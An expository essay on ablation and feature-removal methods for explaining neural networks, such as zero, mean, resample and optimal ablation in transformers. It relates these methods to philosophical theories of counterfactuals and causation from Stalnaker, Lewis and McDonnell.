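# What it means to remove a feature when explaining a neural network

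## Why a removed feature always leaves a value behind

Feature removal is a family of methods for finding out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A researcher takes away one of the network's inputs or disables one of its internal parts, runs the network again, and compares the two outputs. A large difference counts as evidence that the missing piece mattered. Biologists reason the same way when they knock out a gene to learn what it does. But a neural network can't run with a number missing, so the researcher has to put another number in its place. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on that replacement.

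### What a network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, and after that the weights usually stay fixed. The input is a list of numbers. An input feature is one entry in that list, or a group of entries that belong together, such as a patient's age, a pixel in a photograph, or a word in a sentence. A forward pass is one evaluation of the function, from input to output. During a forward pass, each internal component produces a number or list of numbers, called its activation. Researchers remove parts of the internal computation as well as inputs, so "feature" also covers a component's output, or a single direction in the space of its possible activations.

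Most language models are transformers, a type of network that cuts text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In the usual picture, which Li and Subramani (2026) describe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, these numbers enter a shared channel called the residual stream. Each component of the network then reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds its result back in. The components include attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 attention heads in twelve layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a common experiment in which researchers set a single head's contribution to zero, measure the model's performance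 again and take any drop as evidence that the head is causally responsible for part of the computation.

The researcher can't simply leave the head out, because a function of two arguments has no value when given only one. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes this point about inputs. Most models need all their features to make any prediction, so withholding a feature isn't enough to remove it. The same is true inside the network, where the formula for each later component includes the outputs of earlier ones.

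Each head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is arithmetically the same as removing the head. But the later components were trained on totals that always included this head's contribution, and a total without it may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any that natural inputs produce. If a head's output is always near 5, for example, the later layers will process a zero as an extreme value.

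An ordinary trained network has no setting for "absent", but a few models are built with one. Covert and colleagues list a method that replaces some inputs with zeros during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as a missing value. Other methods train a separate model for each combination of available inputs. That avoids the strange totals, but it compares two networks with different weights, so it reveals less about the one the researcher set out to explain.

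### The replacements in use

Ablation means replacing an activation during a run so that it no longer carries its information about the input. If a(x) is a component's activation on input x, then f(x; a ← v) is the network's output on x when the researcher replaces a(x) with a value v. Ablation methods differ only in their choice of v.

| Method | What fills the slot | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | f(x; a ← 0) |
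| Mean ablation | The average activation over a reference set of inputs | f(x; a ← E[a(X′)]) |
| Resample ablation | The activation on another input X′, drawn at random | f(x; a ← a(X′)) |
| Counterfactual ablation | The activation on a matched input π(x) that differs from x in one chosen respect | f(x; a ← a(π(x))) |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that least disturbs the outputs on average | f(x; a ← a*), where a* minimises E[L(f(X; a ← c), f(X))] over constants c |
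| Input baseline | A reference value r for each absent input feature | f(x_S, r), where x_S are the features that stay |

In the table, E is an average over inputs and L is a loss, a number that grows as two outputs become more different. The formulas for internal components follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the optimal version. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant step by step until the loss stops falling.

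Counterfactual ablation, which many papers call activation patching, needs the most preparation. Suppose a sentence says that Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives the apple to somebody. GPT-2 small correctly continues with "John". To test a component's role in this prediction, a researcher runs the same sentence with different names, records the component's activation, and inserts it into the original run. The two sentences are nearly identical, so the inserted value fits the other activations fairly well. However, somebody has to invent a suitable alternative for every input, and many tasks have no obvious one. Li and Janson point out that the inserted value still depends on the original input, through the words the two sentences share. They therefore call the method a partial ablation, and reserve "total ablation" for replacements that are statistically independent of the input,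 such as zero, the mean, a random resample or the optimal constant.

A baseline replaces the value of an input feature, just as these values replace activations. For images it is often a grey or black pixel. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) describe a credit card transaction that a system flagged because it took place abroad. To remove the evidence of location, they suggest replacing the foreign country with the cardholder's home country. The input then still contains a location, but one that makes the transaction look less suspicious. A baseline can also be a distribution of values, over which the researcher averages the network's output.

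A badly chosen baseline can completely hide a feature's importance. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) tested explanations of a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a baseline that replaced removed pixels with zero, the value of a blank pixel. Blank pixels always came out with no importance because replacing zero with zero changes nothing, even though the blank gap at the top of a handwritten four is what distinguishes it from a nine.

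### One component and several answers

A toy example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a component's activation a is 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the network's output is (a − 2)². On the current input a is 3, so the output is 1.

Suppose a network outputs (a − 2)², and the feature a is 1 or 3 equally often, so the output is always 1. Zero ablation sets a to 0, which raises the output by 3, to 4. Mean ablation sets a to 2, the average of 1 and 3, which lowers the output by 1, to 0. Resampling sets a to either 1 or 3, so the output doesn't change. Counterfactual ablation with a partner input on which a is 1 has no effect either. The optimal constant is 1 or 3, since either reproduces the network's normal output on every input.

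If the output is an error score, the researcher who replaced the component with zero will report that it is valuable, and the one who used the mean will report that the network does better without it. The others will report that it makes no difference. All their calculations are correct, but they have answered different questions.

Zero ablation shows what happens when a component contributes nothing to later computation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on the current input. Here the activation of 3 is an average of 2 plus a deviation of 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Somebody who deletes a head permanently to save computing time will also remove both parts, so 4 is the correct forecast for them.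 *Thinking Sparks!* defends its own use of zero on similar grounds, as a test of sensitivity to a head's removal, and doesn't claim that zero is the only correct choice. But 4 is misleading for somebody who wants to know what information the head carries. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that zero ablation often gives noisy results because it can introduce disruptions that never arise when the model runs normally.

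Mean ablation addresses the narrower question of what the output would be if the component stayed at its typical level whatever the input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), among others, defends it on the grounds that it lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation. That defence fails in the toy case, where the mean of a is 2 but a is never 2. An average of values that occur naturally need not occur naturally itself. The output at the average activation also differs from the average output, since the first is 0 and the second is 1. The two are bound to agree if the output is a linear function of a. Covert and colleagues note the corresponding assumption behind replacing an input with its mean, and add that it rarely holds for the complicated models that people want explained.

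Resampling tests whether it matters that the activation came from this input rather than another. In the toy network the output does not change, which shows that it does not depend on the component's distinction between two kinds of input. Counterfactual ablation tests one chosen difference between inputs, such as which name appears in the sentence. It can do more than erase information, because the inserted activation comes from an input with a different correct answer and may push the network towards that answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a replacement "actively misleading" and therefore predicts a larger loss of accuracy from this method than from replacing the activation with zero or the mean.

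Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed, at best, without the component. They justify this question by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement itself does, either because the network now processes the input as if it were a different one, or because the inserted value conflicts with everything else in the run and later activations stop making sense. Every total ablation deletes the same information. If one hurts more than another, the extra harm must be spoofing, so the least harmful one gives the cleanest measure of deletion. A constant replacement is enough to reach this minimum, because the expected harm of a random replacement that ignores the input is an average of the harms of fixed constants, and an average is never smaller than its smallest member.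 By this standard, the whole rise of 3 under zero ablation and the whole fall of 1 under mean ablation are spoofing.

Several methods can give the same result of "no effect" because the toy network doesn't use the difference between 1 and 3. If the output is changed to a itself, that difference matters. The average squared distance from the normal outputs is then 5 for zero ablation, 2 for resampling and 1 for the mean, which in this case is also the optimal constant. All three methods show that the component matters, but their measurements of how much differ by up to a factor of five.

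Optimal ablation determines the loss but not which alternative run the researcher is describing. In the first network, replacement values of 1 and 3 tie for the lowest loss. If the computer returns 3, the ablated run on the present input is identical to the actual one. The replacement still counts as an ablation because it also sets the component to 3 on the other half of the inputs. But a researcher who wanted to know what this activation did on this input would be comparing the run with itself. Resampling also produces an identical run half of the time.

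*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places all replacement values on a single scale. Zero, the mean and a resampled activation fall at different points on it, and those points shift from one pair of inputs to the next. A researcher who picks one of these methods is choosing a rule for setting the value, and the data determine how strong the intervention is in each case.

### Three choices behind an explanation

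An explanation depends on other choices besides the replacement value. In 2020 Covert, Lundberg and Lee collected 26 existing methods, most of them originally presented as separate techniques, and showed that three choices specify each one. The first is how the method removes features. The second is which model behaviour it examines: the prediction for one case, the error on that case, or the error over a whole dataset. The third is how it summarises each feature's influence, for example by removing features one at a time, or by averaging over many combinations of present and absent features as Shapley values do.

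Methods that look unrelated often share two of the three choices. Occlusion and RISE, two ways of finding the important regions of an image, both set pixels to zero and examine the model's prediction. Occlusion removes one region at a time, whereas RISE hides random sets of regions and averages the predictions made while a given region is visible. Permutation tests and leave-one-covariate-out both remove a single feature and measure the error over a dataset, but they remove it differently. Permutation tests replace the feature's values with values from other rows of the data, while leave-one-covariate-out involves training a new model without the feature.

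The framework also includes a test of whether a method removes anything. Covert and colleagues require that the output after removal not depend on the values of the withheld features. Blurring part of a photograph fails this test because a blurred mountain is still recognisable. Their requirement, which applies to inputs, came four years before Li and Janson's similar distinction between total and partial ablation. The test excludes some replacements, but it allows zero, any other constant and any distribution that does not depend on the withheld values.

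Researchers who work on internal activations face much the same decisions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image-recognition network, states that results depend on the choice of replacement value, metric and reference distribution, and that papers often leave these choices implicit.

### Counterfactuals, possible worlds and structural causal models

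In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues trace feature removal to a much older form of reasoning, in which a person judges an event's influence by imagining that it hadn't happened. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual, and John Stuart Mill described the same principle in the nineteenth century as the method of difference. Covert and colleagues concede that "it is not obvious how to do this" with a model, because keeping some features while subtracting others requires deciding what replaces the subtracted ones. Philosophers have long debated the equivalent decision in ordinary life.

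A counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical possibility, typically one contrary to fact, such as "if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains why such sentences are closely tied to causal claims and why their meaning can vary with context. W. V. Quine's example imagines Caesar in command during the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's ruthlessness will say he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his weaponry may say he would have used catapults. The words "if Caesar had been in charge" do not specify which facts about Caesar to keep and which to change to fit the twentieth century. The condition "if this head had contributed nothing" is incomplete in a similar way.

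Philosophers make the gap precise with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea through everyday thoughts, such as that a battle one side won could have gone the other way, or that a species that survived could have died out. On the most popular account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the closest worlds where its first half holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. When people wonder what would have happened if a glass had fallen, they ignore worlds in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around it. An ablated run resembles a very small possible world, with one supposition made true and everything else computed from there. These sources don't propose that comparison, but it is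 useful in practice because it turns the choice of a replacement value into a question about which world is closest.

A structural causal model provides a mechanical way to work out the supposition. It consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines one variable's value from the values of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob at 3 (high), the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and solves the rest again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3 because it is upstream of the flame. This procedure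 is called an intervention, and an ablation is an intervention inside a network. Li and Subramani write their zero ablation as do(S ← 0), where S is the set of components they remove, using the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for interventions.

Neural networks are unusually convenient for causal reasoning because their equations are all known, and a researcher can replace any of them exactly and watch the result. Fernández-Loría and colleagues remark that this makes causes easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature. Once a researcher specifies a value, they can determine exactly what the network would have done with it. But every intervention needs such a value, and the causal formalism does not supply it. This problem is easy to miss in the grill example because whoever wrote the model decided that a flame of 0 means "off", whereas nobody assigned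 such a meaning to the zero of an attention head.

The sources so far contain several possible standards for choosing the alternative that a removal describes. Li and Janson would choose the value that does the least damage. Covert and colleagues favour averaging over the values that are probable given the remaining features, at least when the aim is to learn about the data, but allow that other removals may suit someone interested in the model's mechanism. Fernández-Loría and colleagues want a plausible alternative, and say that plausibility depends on context. A follower of Lewis would look for the smallest departure from what actually happened. These standards already conflict in the toy network, where the actual activation was 3. The value 2 is closer to 3 than 1 is, but 2 never occurs, while 1 occurs on half of all inputs. The standard of least damage would allow the activation to stay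 at 3.

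## Thought experiments about the closest possible world

The replacement value closest to the actual activation doesn't necessarily give the closest possible world, because a world also includes everything that results from the change. Philosophers have tested ideas of closeness on imagined cases, mostly about people and ordinary objects, and they usually start from the theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis.

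### One closest world or several

*A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) begins with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the "if" clause to their beliefs for the sake of argument, change any beliefs that conflict with it, and ask whether the "then" clause now holds. Stalnaker's theory replaces this imagined set of beliefs with the closest possible world.

A selection function f takes a supposition A and a starting world w and returns a single world f(A, w). "If A, then C" is true at w if C is true at f(A, w). Stalnaker requires A to be true in the selected world. If A is already true at w, f must return w itself, as when a researcher "removes" a pixel by setting it to zero and its value was already zero. The selections for different suppositions must also fit a single ordering of worlds by their resemblance to w. Many functions satisfy these requirements, and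 Stalnaker leaves the choice among them to context.

Under the closest-world theory, adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. "If I struck this match, it would light" can be true while "if I soaked this match overnight and struck it, it would light" is false, because the closest world where I strike the match differs from the closest world where I soak it first. Similarly, the effect of removing one attention head doesn't determine the effect of removing it along with another.

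Lewis denied that there is always exactly one closest world. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) restates the definition from his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*: "if A, then C" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. Several worlds can tie for closest, and C must then hold in all of them. The definition also covers suppositions that have no closest world. For example, if closeness depends on the size of an activation, there is no closest world where the activation is greater than 3, because 3.01 is closer than 3.1, 3.001 is closer still, and so on without end.

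Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories disagree about a coin that was never tossed. Stalnaker's theory selects a single closest world, where the coin either lands heads or doesn't, so either "if I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" or "if I had tossed it, it would not have landed heads" is true. This principle is called Conditional Excluded Middle. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, notes that it belongs to Stalnaker's logic and that Lewis rejects it. For Lewis, a heads world and a tails world can be equally close, and then both conditionals are false. Stalnaker supports the principle with evidence from how people disagree. Someone who rejects "if Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" normally replies that we would still be in it, which keeps the supposition and denies the outcome.

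Replacing an activation with one constant follows Stalnaker's approach, because it considers a single alternative run. Resample ablation considers many alternatives, but researchers usually report the average result. Neither Stalnaker's theory nor Lewis's uses such an average, because Stalnaker's selects one world and Lewis's requires the outcome to hold in every world tied for closest.

### Nixon and the button

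In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine published an objection that several others had also raised. Suppose that President Nixon never pressed the nuclear launch button and that no nuclear war ever happens. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and a fault stopped the signal would be far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. If we judge the conditional by the most similar world, it comes out false.

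Lewis replied that everyday judgements of similarity are the wrong guide. He started from conditionals that people already accept and looked for a kind of similarity that would make them true. For simplicity, he supposed that the laws of nature were deterministic, that the launch system worked perfectly, and that nobody could stop it. He then compared several worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

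The world that gives the right answer matches actual history until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain. This is a small miracle, meaning a local violation of the actual laws. He presses the button, and the war follows without any further violation.

Under deterministic laws, as Lewis defines them, two worlds that obey them and differ at one moment differ at every moment. A world that differed from ours without a miracle would therefore differ throughout its history. Lewis concludes that a long stretch of exact match with our world counts for more than avoiding a small miracle.

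Fine's world needs a second small miracle, which stops the signal on its way to the rockets. This prevents the war but doesn't restore an exact match with our world, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the wire is slightly warm, and a tape has recorded the click. Lewis decides that approximate resemblance doesn't justify even one extra small miracle. An exact match would require erasing every trace, including Nixon's memories and the light that has already left through the window. That would take a vast number of miracles of different kinds, and Lewis thinks even a future identical to ours doesn't justify them.

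These comparisons give four criteria of closeness, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large violations of law that involve many places and many kinds of process.
2. Make the region of exact match with the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things that people care about greatly.

By this ranking, the world with the war is the closest. In *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, Pruss (2003) calls the criteria "rigged" to answer Fine. Lewis did choose them to fit verdicts he already trusted, so they should be judged by whether they give the right verdicts in other cases.

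### Changing the past to fit the present

Lewis uses an example from P. B. Downing to illustrate backtracking, in which a person imagining an event also revises its earlier causes. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. Someone who backtracks would reason that if Jim asked, there must have been no quarrel, and so Jack would help.

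Lewis accepts backtracking in some contexts and observes that people often signal it with the phrase "would have to have been". In the standard context, they keep the past fixed, so the quarrel still took place and Jim somehow overcame his pride. Lewis attributes this change to a small miracle.

Even then, the past can't stay fixed right up to the supposed event. Suppose a match is a foot away from its box. To strike the box at this instant, it would have to cover that foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a short transition, during which events begin to differ from what actually happened.

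### The egg that Gretta didn't crack

Lewis wanted to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not, and none of his criteria for closeness refers to the direction of time. He attributed the difference to the many traces that events leave behind. A small miracle can make a world depart from ours, but he thought only a huge one could make a world with a different past match ours exactly from then on.

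Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that a small change can be enough. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would construct a world where she doesn't crack the egg by having a few neurons fire just before 8:00, so that she puts it back in the refrigerator. Elga starts instead from the state of the world at 8:05, shifts a few molecules in the pan, and uses the same laws to work out what must have happened earlier.

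A film of the actual events, played in reverse, would show the egg uncooking and leaping back into its shell. This depends on precise coordination between vibrations in the pan and waves in the air, and shifting a few molecules would disrupt it. Played in reverse, the altered history shows an egg that sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots. Played forward, it shows rotten slime that grows fresher and warms up by itself until, at 8:05, it looks like an egg Gretta has just cooked, and she remembers cracking it.

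Elga's bizarre world matches ours exactly after 8:05 and requires one small miracle. Lewis's preferred world also requires one small miracle, but it matches ours until just before 8:00. Pruss points out that the universe's future is probably longer than its past, so a world like Elga's would match ours exactly over a larger region. Lewis's ranking would then make the statement "If Gretta hadn't cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05" false.

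Jonathan Schaffer replies that only regions causally independent of whether the supposition is true should count toward a match, as *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?* (Dohrn 2019) explains. The cooked egg and Gretta's memory depend on her cracking the egg, so reproducing them doesn't make Elga's world any closer. What happened before 8:00 doesn't depend on it, so matching those events still makes Lewis's preferred world closer.

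Dohrn considers this the most promising kind of reply, but it conflicts with Lewis's hope of defining causation in terms of counterfactuals. The definition would be circular if the counterfactuals already relied on facts about causes. *On Lewis, Schaffer and the non-reductive evaluation of counterfactuals* (Northcott, 2009) presents a counterexample even to Schaffer's version and recommends working from an explicit causal structure instead.

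### An ablation as a small miracle

Pruss notes that Lewis's small miracles resemble interventions. Neither philosopher discusses neural networks, but the comparison extends to them. The weights correspond to the laws of nature, and an ablation breaks those laws in one place.

| Stage | Nixon presses the button | A researcher ablates one component | A researcher runs the network on a different input |
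|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | History matches the actual world exactly | Everything upstream matches the actual run exactly | The input differs, and so may every activation that depends on it |
| The change | A few neurons fire in breach of the laws | The researcher overwrites a value that the weights had fixed | No breach occurs |
| After the change | The laws lead to war | The weights determine the later activations and the output | The weights determine everything |

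A miracle in Lewis's sense breaks the laws of the actual world, but not those of the world in which it happens. Similarly, an ablated run departs from what the original network's weights would compute, but it is an ordinary run of another network in which the ablated component always outputs the replacement value.

Running the network on a different input corresponds to Lewis's world without miracles, and to backtracking. Suppose a researcher gives GPT-2 small the sentence in which Mary gives John the apple, and asks what it would have predicted if one of its heads had carried a different name. The backtracking answer is that the sentence would have had to contain a different name. A different name in the sentence also changes every other component that responds to names, so the researcher can't tell from the new prediction how much this head contributed.

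Counterfactual ablation avoids this problem because it takes only one activation from the second run and leaves everything upstream unchanged. Conditional Shapley values are closer to backtracking, because they fill in absent input features by inferring likely values from the present ones.

Ablation doesn't need Lewis's transition period. The match had to cross a foot of air, but a researcher can change an activation from 3 to 0 with no values in between. Because the change is abrupt, the new value may conflict with the other activations in the run, which is part of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

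### Where the ranking fails for networks

A forward pass runs from input to output, so a researcher does not need a theory of similarity to establish its direction. Lewis's ranking would give absurd results here. Suppose a researcher sets a head's output to zero. One further edit, adding the missing numbers back into the residual stream before any later component reads it, would make the rest of the run match the actual run exactly. That edit is one small miracle, whereas erasing the traces of Nixon's action would take countless miracles, so the ranking would favor a run in which the ablation has no later effect.

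Lewis ranks exact match above the avoidance of small miracles. The run with the second edit would therefore be closer than the ordinary ablated run, and every head would make no difference. Lewis expects his asymmetry to fail in very simple worlds, such as one containing a single atom. A transformer is far more complicated, but it also lacks the widely scattered traces his argument relies on.

Schaffer's amendment removes this problem. Everything the ablation changes downstream depends causally on the head, so a match there doesn't count toward similarity, and the second edit is an unnecessary breach. The circularity that worries philosophers is not a problem here, because we already know from the network's architecture which activations can affect which others.

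The amendment doesn't help when a researcher ablates many components at once. Pruss imagines that Nixon did press the button, after a decision that depended on a single neuron, and that a thousand independent devices along the cable cut off the signal. Surely, if none of the devices had gone off, there would have been a nuclear war. But disabling them all would take a thousand miracles, while a single miracle in Nixon's brain would give them nothing to react to. So the closest world by Lewis's ranking is one in which Nixon never presses the button and there is no war.

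In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward gives a general version of this conflict. A cause produces an effect both directly and through many intermediaries. An intervention that removes all the intermediaries leaves the original cause in place, so the effect still occurs. On Lewis's ranking, if there are enough intermediaries, the closest world without them is one in which the original cause is also missing, so the effect does not occur. Researchers who ablate thirty of GPT-2 small's heads follow the interventionist approach. They make thirty separate changes and leave the upstream computation alone, even if one change to an early activation would have silenced all thirty heads.

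Lewis also considered a simpler analysis, which suits ablation better. It keeps the past as it was, changes the present no more than the supposition requires, and lets the laws determine what follows. He rejected it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions that aren't about a particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and because it rules out in advance exceptions such as time travel. Neither problem matters for a forward pass. The simpler analysis permits thirty breaches as easily as one. Structural equations handle the gas grill in much the same way, by changing the flame and leaving the gas level alone.

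### Which replacement value is closest

Even the simpler analysis requires the researcher to change the present no more than necessary, and how much must change depends on the supposition. "If this head had output zero" specifies the output, but "if this head had not done what it did" leaves many outputs possible, just as there are many ways for Gretta not to crack an egg.

Replacing a component's value with the nearest number doesn't help much. If the value is 3, the nearest alternatives are numbers like 2.999, and such a small change will usually have almost no effect on the output. The researcher would be measuring the network's sensitivity to small changes instead of the effect of removing the component.

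Lewis's ranking gives approximate similarity little or no weight, so it doesn't automatically put the nearest number first. In the toy network, where the output is (a − 2)² and the actual output is 1, it would rank a replacement of 1 above both 2.999 and 0, because a replacement of 1 keeps the output at exactly 1, which counts as extra match. Choosing a replacement this way resembles applying Li and Janson's standard of least damage to a single run, and it biases the comparison towards finding no effect.

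With Schaffer's amendment, the output no longer counts toward closeness, and the three replacements tie because each involves one local breach and the same exact match upstream. Only the replacement of 1 leaves the output unchanged. On Lewis's semantics, it is then false that the output would have changed if the activation had been different, and also false that it would have stayed the same. On Stalnaker's, one of these conditionals is true, but his formal requirements don't determine which.

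Lewis could refine his criteria by checking them against conditionals that hardly anybody doubts, such as the one about Nixon. Researchers have no similar set of agreed answers about what a network would have done without one of its heads, because they run the ablation to find that out.

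## What it takes for an event not to happen

Claims about ordinary causes are incomplete in the same way. In 1973 David Lewis based a theory of causation on the idea that an event's effects wouldn't have happened without it. On this view, drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death because he wouldn't have died if he hadn't drunk it. But there are many ways for Socrates not to drink hemlock. He might have thrown himself off a cliff instead and died anyway. Lewis's rule of considering only the possible worlds most similar to ours excludes the cliff, but it creates the opposite problem.

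### The near copy

The closest world without an event is one where something almost identical happens in its place. Lewis (2004) points out in *Causation as Influence* that this near copy would probably have much the same effects. McDonnell (2016) applies the point to Socrates in *The Non-occurrence of Events*. If Socrates had drunk slightly less hemlock, that exact drinking wouldn't have occurred, but he would still have died, so the hemlock would not count as a cause of his death.

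Lewis thought that people have never decided how much an event can change before it becomes a different event, so it is unsettled whether drinking slightly less would have been the same event in a different version. When he postponed a seminar talk from October to December, he regarded it as the same talk, although the delay probably changed the discussion a good deal. Yet he thought that the outlaw Ned Kelly would have died a different death if he had not been hanged.

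None of the philosophers in this debate discusses ablation, but replacing an activation of 3 with 2.999 creates a near copy in the same way. Suppose the network outputs 1 if the activation a is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The output depends only on a, but it stays at 1 when a is changed from 3 to 2.999 or even 2.5. Similarly, a slightly smaller dose of hemlock is still fatal if the original dose was large.

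### Excision and the void

Lewis's first solution was to stop using the closest world in these cases. He wrote that when people suppose an event didn't happen, they imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with nothing like it left behind. Under this approach, Socrates drinks no hemlock at all and lives.

In a passage from *Causation: A User's Guide* (2013) that McDonnell quotes, L. A. Paul and Ned Hall ask what this excision would leave behind and suggest an answer: "The Void?" If every part of the event disappeared, there would be a hole in space where Socrates and his cup had been. Its sudden appearance would disturb everything around it, so almost any event would have far more effects than common sense allows.

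Zero ablation is the closest equivalent to Lewis's excision, and it is better defined. Subtracting a head's output from the residual stream is simple arithmetic, but no comparable operation specifies what the world would be like with Socrates' drinking removed.

The void objection still applies to the later components, which depend on the head's usual contribution. If a head's output is the same on every input, it carries no information about any particular sentence, but removing it may still disrupt the processing of every sentence. A researcher who attributed those disruptions to the head's processing of one sentence would find too many effects.

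### Different standards for causes and effects

Excision and slight change are two standards for what it takes for an event not to occur. McDonnell observes that a theory can choose either standard for the cause and either for the effect, which gives four combinations. To test them, McDonnell imagines that Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. We may suppose that the ball's colour makes no difference to the breaking.

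| Cause | Effect | The throw is a cause if | Result for Suzy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excised | Excised | removing it completely would remove every aspect of the breaking | Not a cause, since the glass would have the same colour anyway |
| Changed | Changed | any change to it would change the breaking somehow | Not a cause, since a green ball would have broken the bottle in the same way |
| Changed | Excised | any change to it would remove every aspect of the breaking | Not a cause, again because of the green ball |
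| Excised | Changed | removing it completely would change the breaking somehow | A cause |

Suzy's throw obviously broke the bottle, so only the last combination gives the right answer. But as it stands, it counts too many things as causes. The gravity of a distant star slightly changes how the bottle breaks, so the star would be a cause too. Removing an event completely also raises the problem of the void again.

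McDonnell solves this by considering only an event's essential features, those that characterise it in a given context. An effect fails to occur if it loses at least one essential feature, while a cause is excised if it loses all of them. The distant star is no longer a cause, because the bottle would still have smashed without it. And if the essential feature of Suzy's action is that she threw the ball, we can excise the action by having her keep hold of the ball, without leaving a hole in space.

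On the resulting test, c causes e if, in all the closest worlds where c does not even partly occur, e does not wholly occur. An event partly occurs if at least one of its essential features is present. If an event has only one essential feature, losing one is the same as losing all, which McDonnell thinks is partly why philosophers overlooked the difference for so long.

Ablation experiments usually follow the last row of the table. The researcher replaces a whole activation and looks for some change in the output. Almost any replacement will change the output probabilities in some distant decimal place, much as the star changes how the bottle breaks, so the researcher has to decide which change counts, such as GPT-2 small no longer predicting "John".

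For the cause, the choice of essential feature can determine the replacement value. If the essential feature is that the head contributes anything at all, removing it means setting the head's output to zero. If the essential feature is how far the output departs from its average on this input, removing it means setting the output to that average, the only value with no departure. This is mean ablation, which therefore corresponds best to McDonnell's refined form of excision. It is neither a minimal change, because the mean may be far from the actual value, nor complete excision, because the head's usual contribution remains.

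The match is imperfect when the average never occurs naturally. In the closest world where Suzy doesn't throw the ball, she does something else ordinary. Mean ablation can be more like averaging a throw with a refusal to throw, which isn't something Suzy could do. McDonnell also doesn't settle how context determines which features are essential, so a researcher needs a separate reason for treating the departure from the average as essential.

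If causes and effects are held to different standards, one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. McDonnell adapts an example from Douglas Ehring in which somebody throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame sets the curtains alight. The salts caused the purple flame, and the purple flame caused the curtains to burn, but the salts didn't cause the curtains to burn. They affected only the flame's colour, which made no difference to whether the curtains burned.

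Two successful ablations don't establish that one component affects a network's output through another. Suppose head A affects only the part of head B's output that encodes a verb's tense, and the network's next word depends only on the part that encodes a name. Ablating A changes B's output, and ablating B changes the next word, but A has no effect on the next word. The researcher also has to test whether the change A makes to B's output affects the next word.

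### Varying the cause

Lewis's second remedy is to consider many versions of the cause and ask how the effect would have varied with them, so he doesn't have to define non-occurrence. An alteration of an event is a fully specific version of it, or a fully specific event similar to it. In different alterations of Suzy's throw, she might throw a moment earlier, aim at the bottle's neck or use a heavier rock. Lewis doesn't need to decide which of these would still be the same throw.

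Suppose C and E are distinct events that both happened. C influences E if we can list many alterations of C, none too distant from what happened, and match each with the alteration of E that would have followed, and those alterations of E are not all the same. The list may include the complete absence of C but doesn't have to. Lewis compares this to investigating a complicated machine by wiggling one part at a time and watching what else wiggles.

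He then defines causation as a chain of influence, in which C influences one event, which influences another, and so on to E. He needs the chain because influence can be lost over several steps. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and is ready to take control if Jones is going to do the wrong thing. Jones does the right thing on his own. Changing his initial brain state would have made no difference to his behaviour, because the neuroscientist would have stepped in. But his initial brain state influenced his brain state just after the reading, when it was too late to intervene, and that later state influenced what he did.

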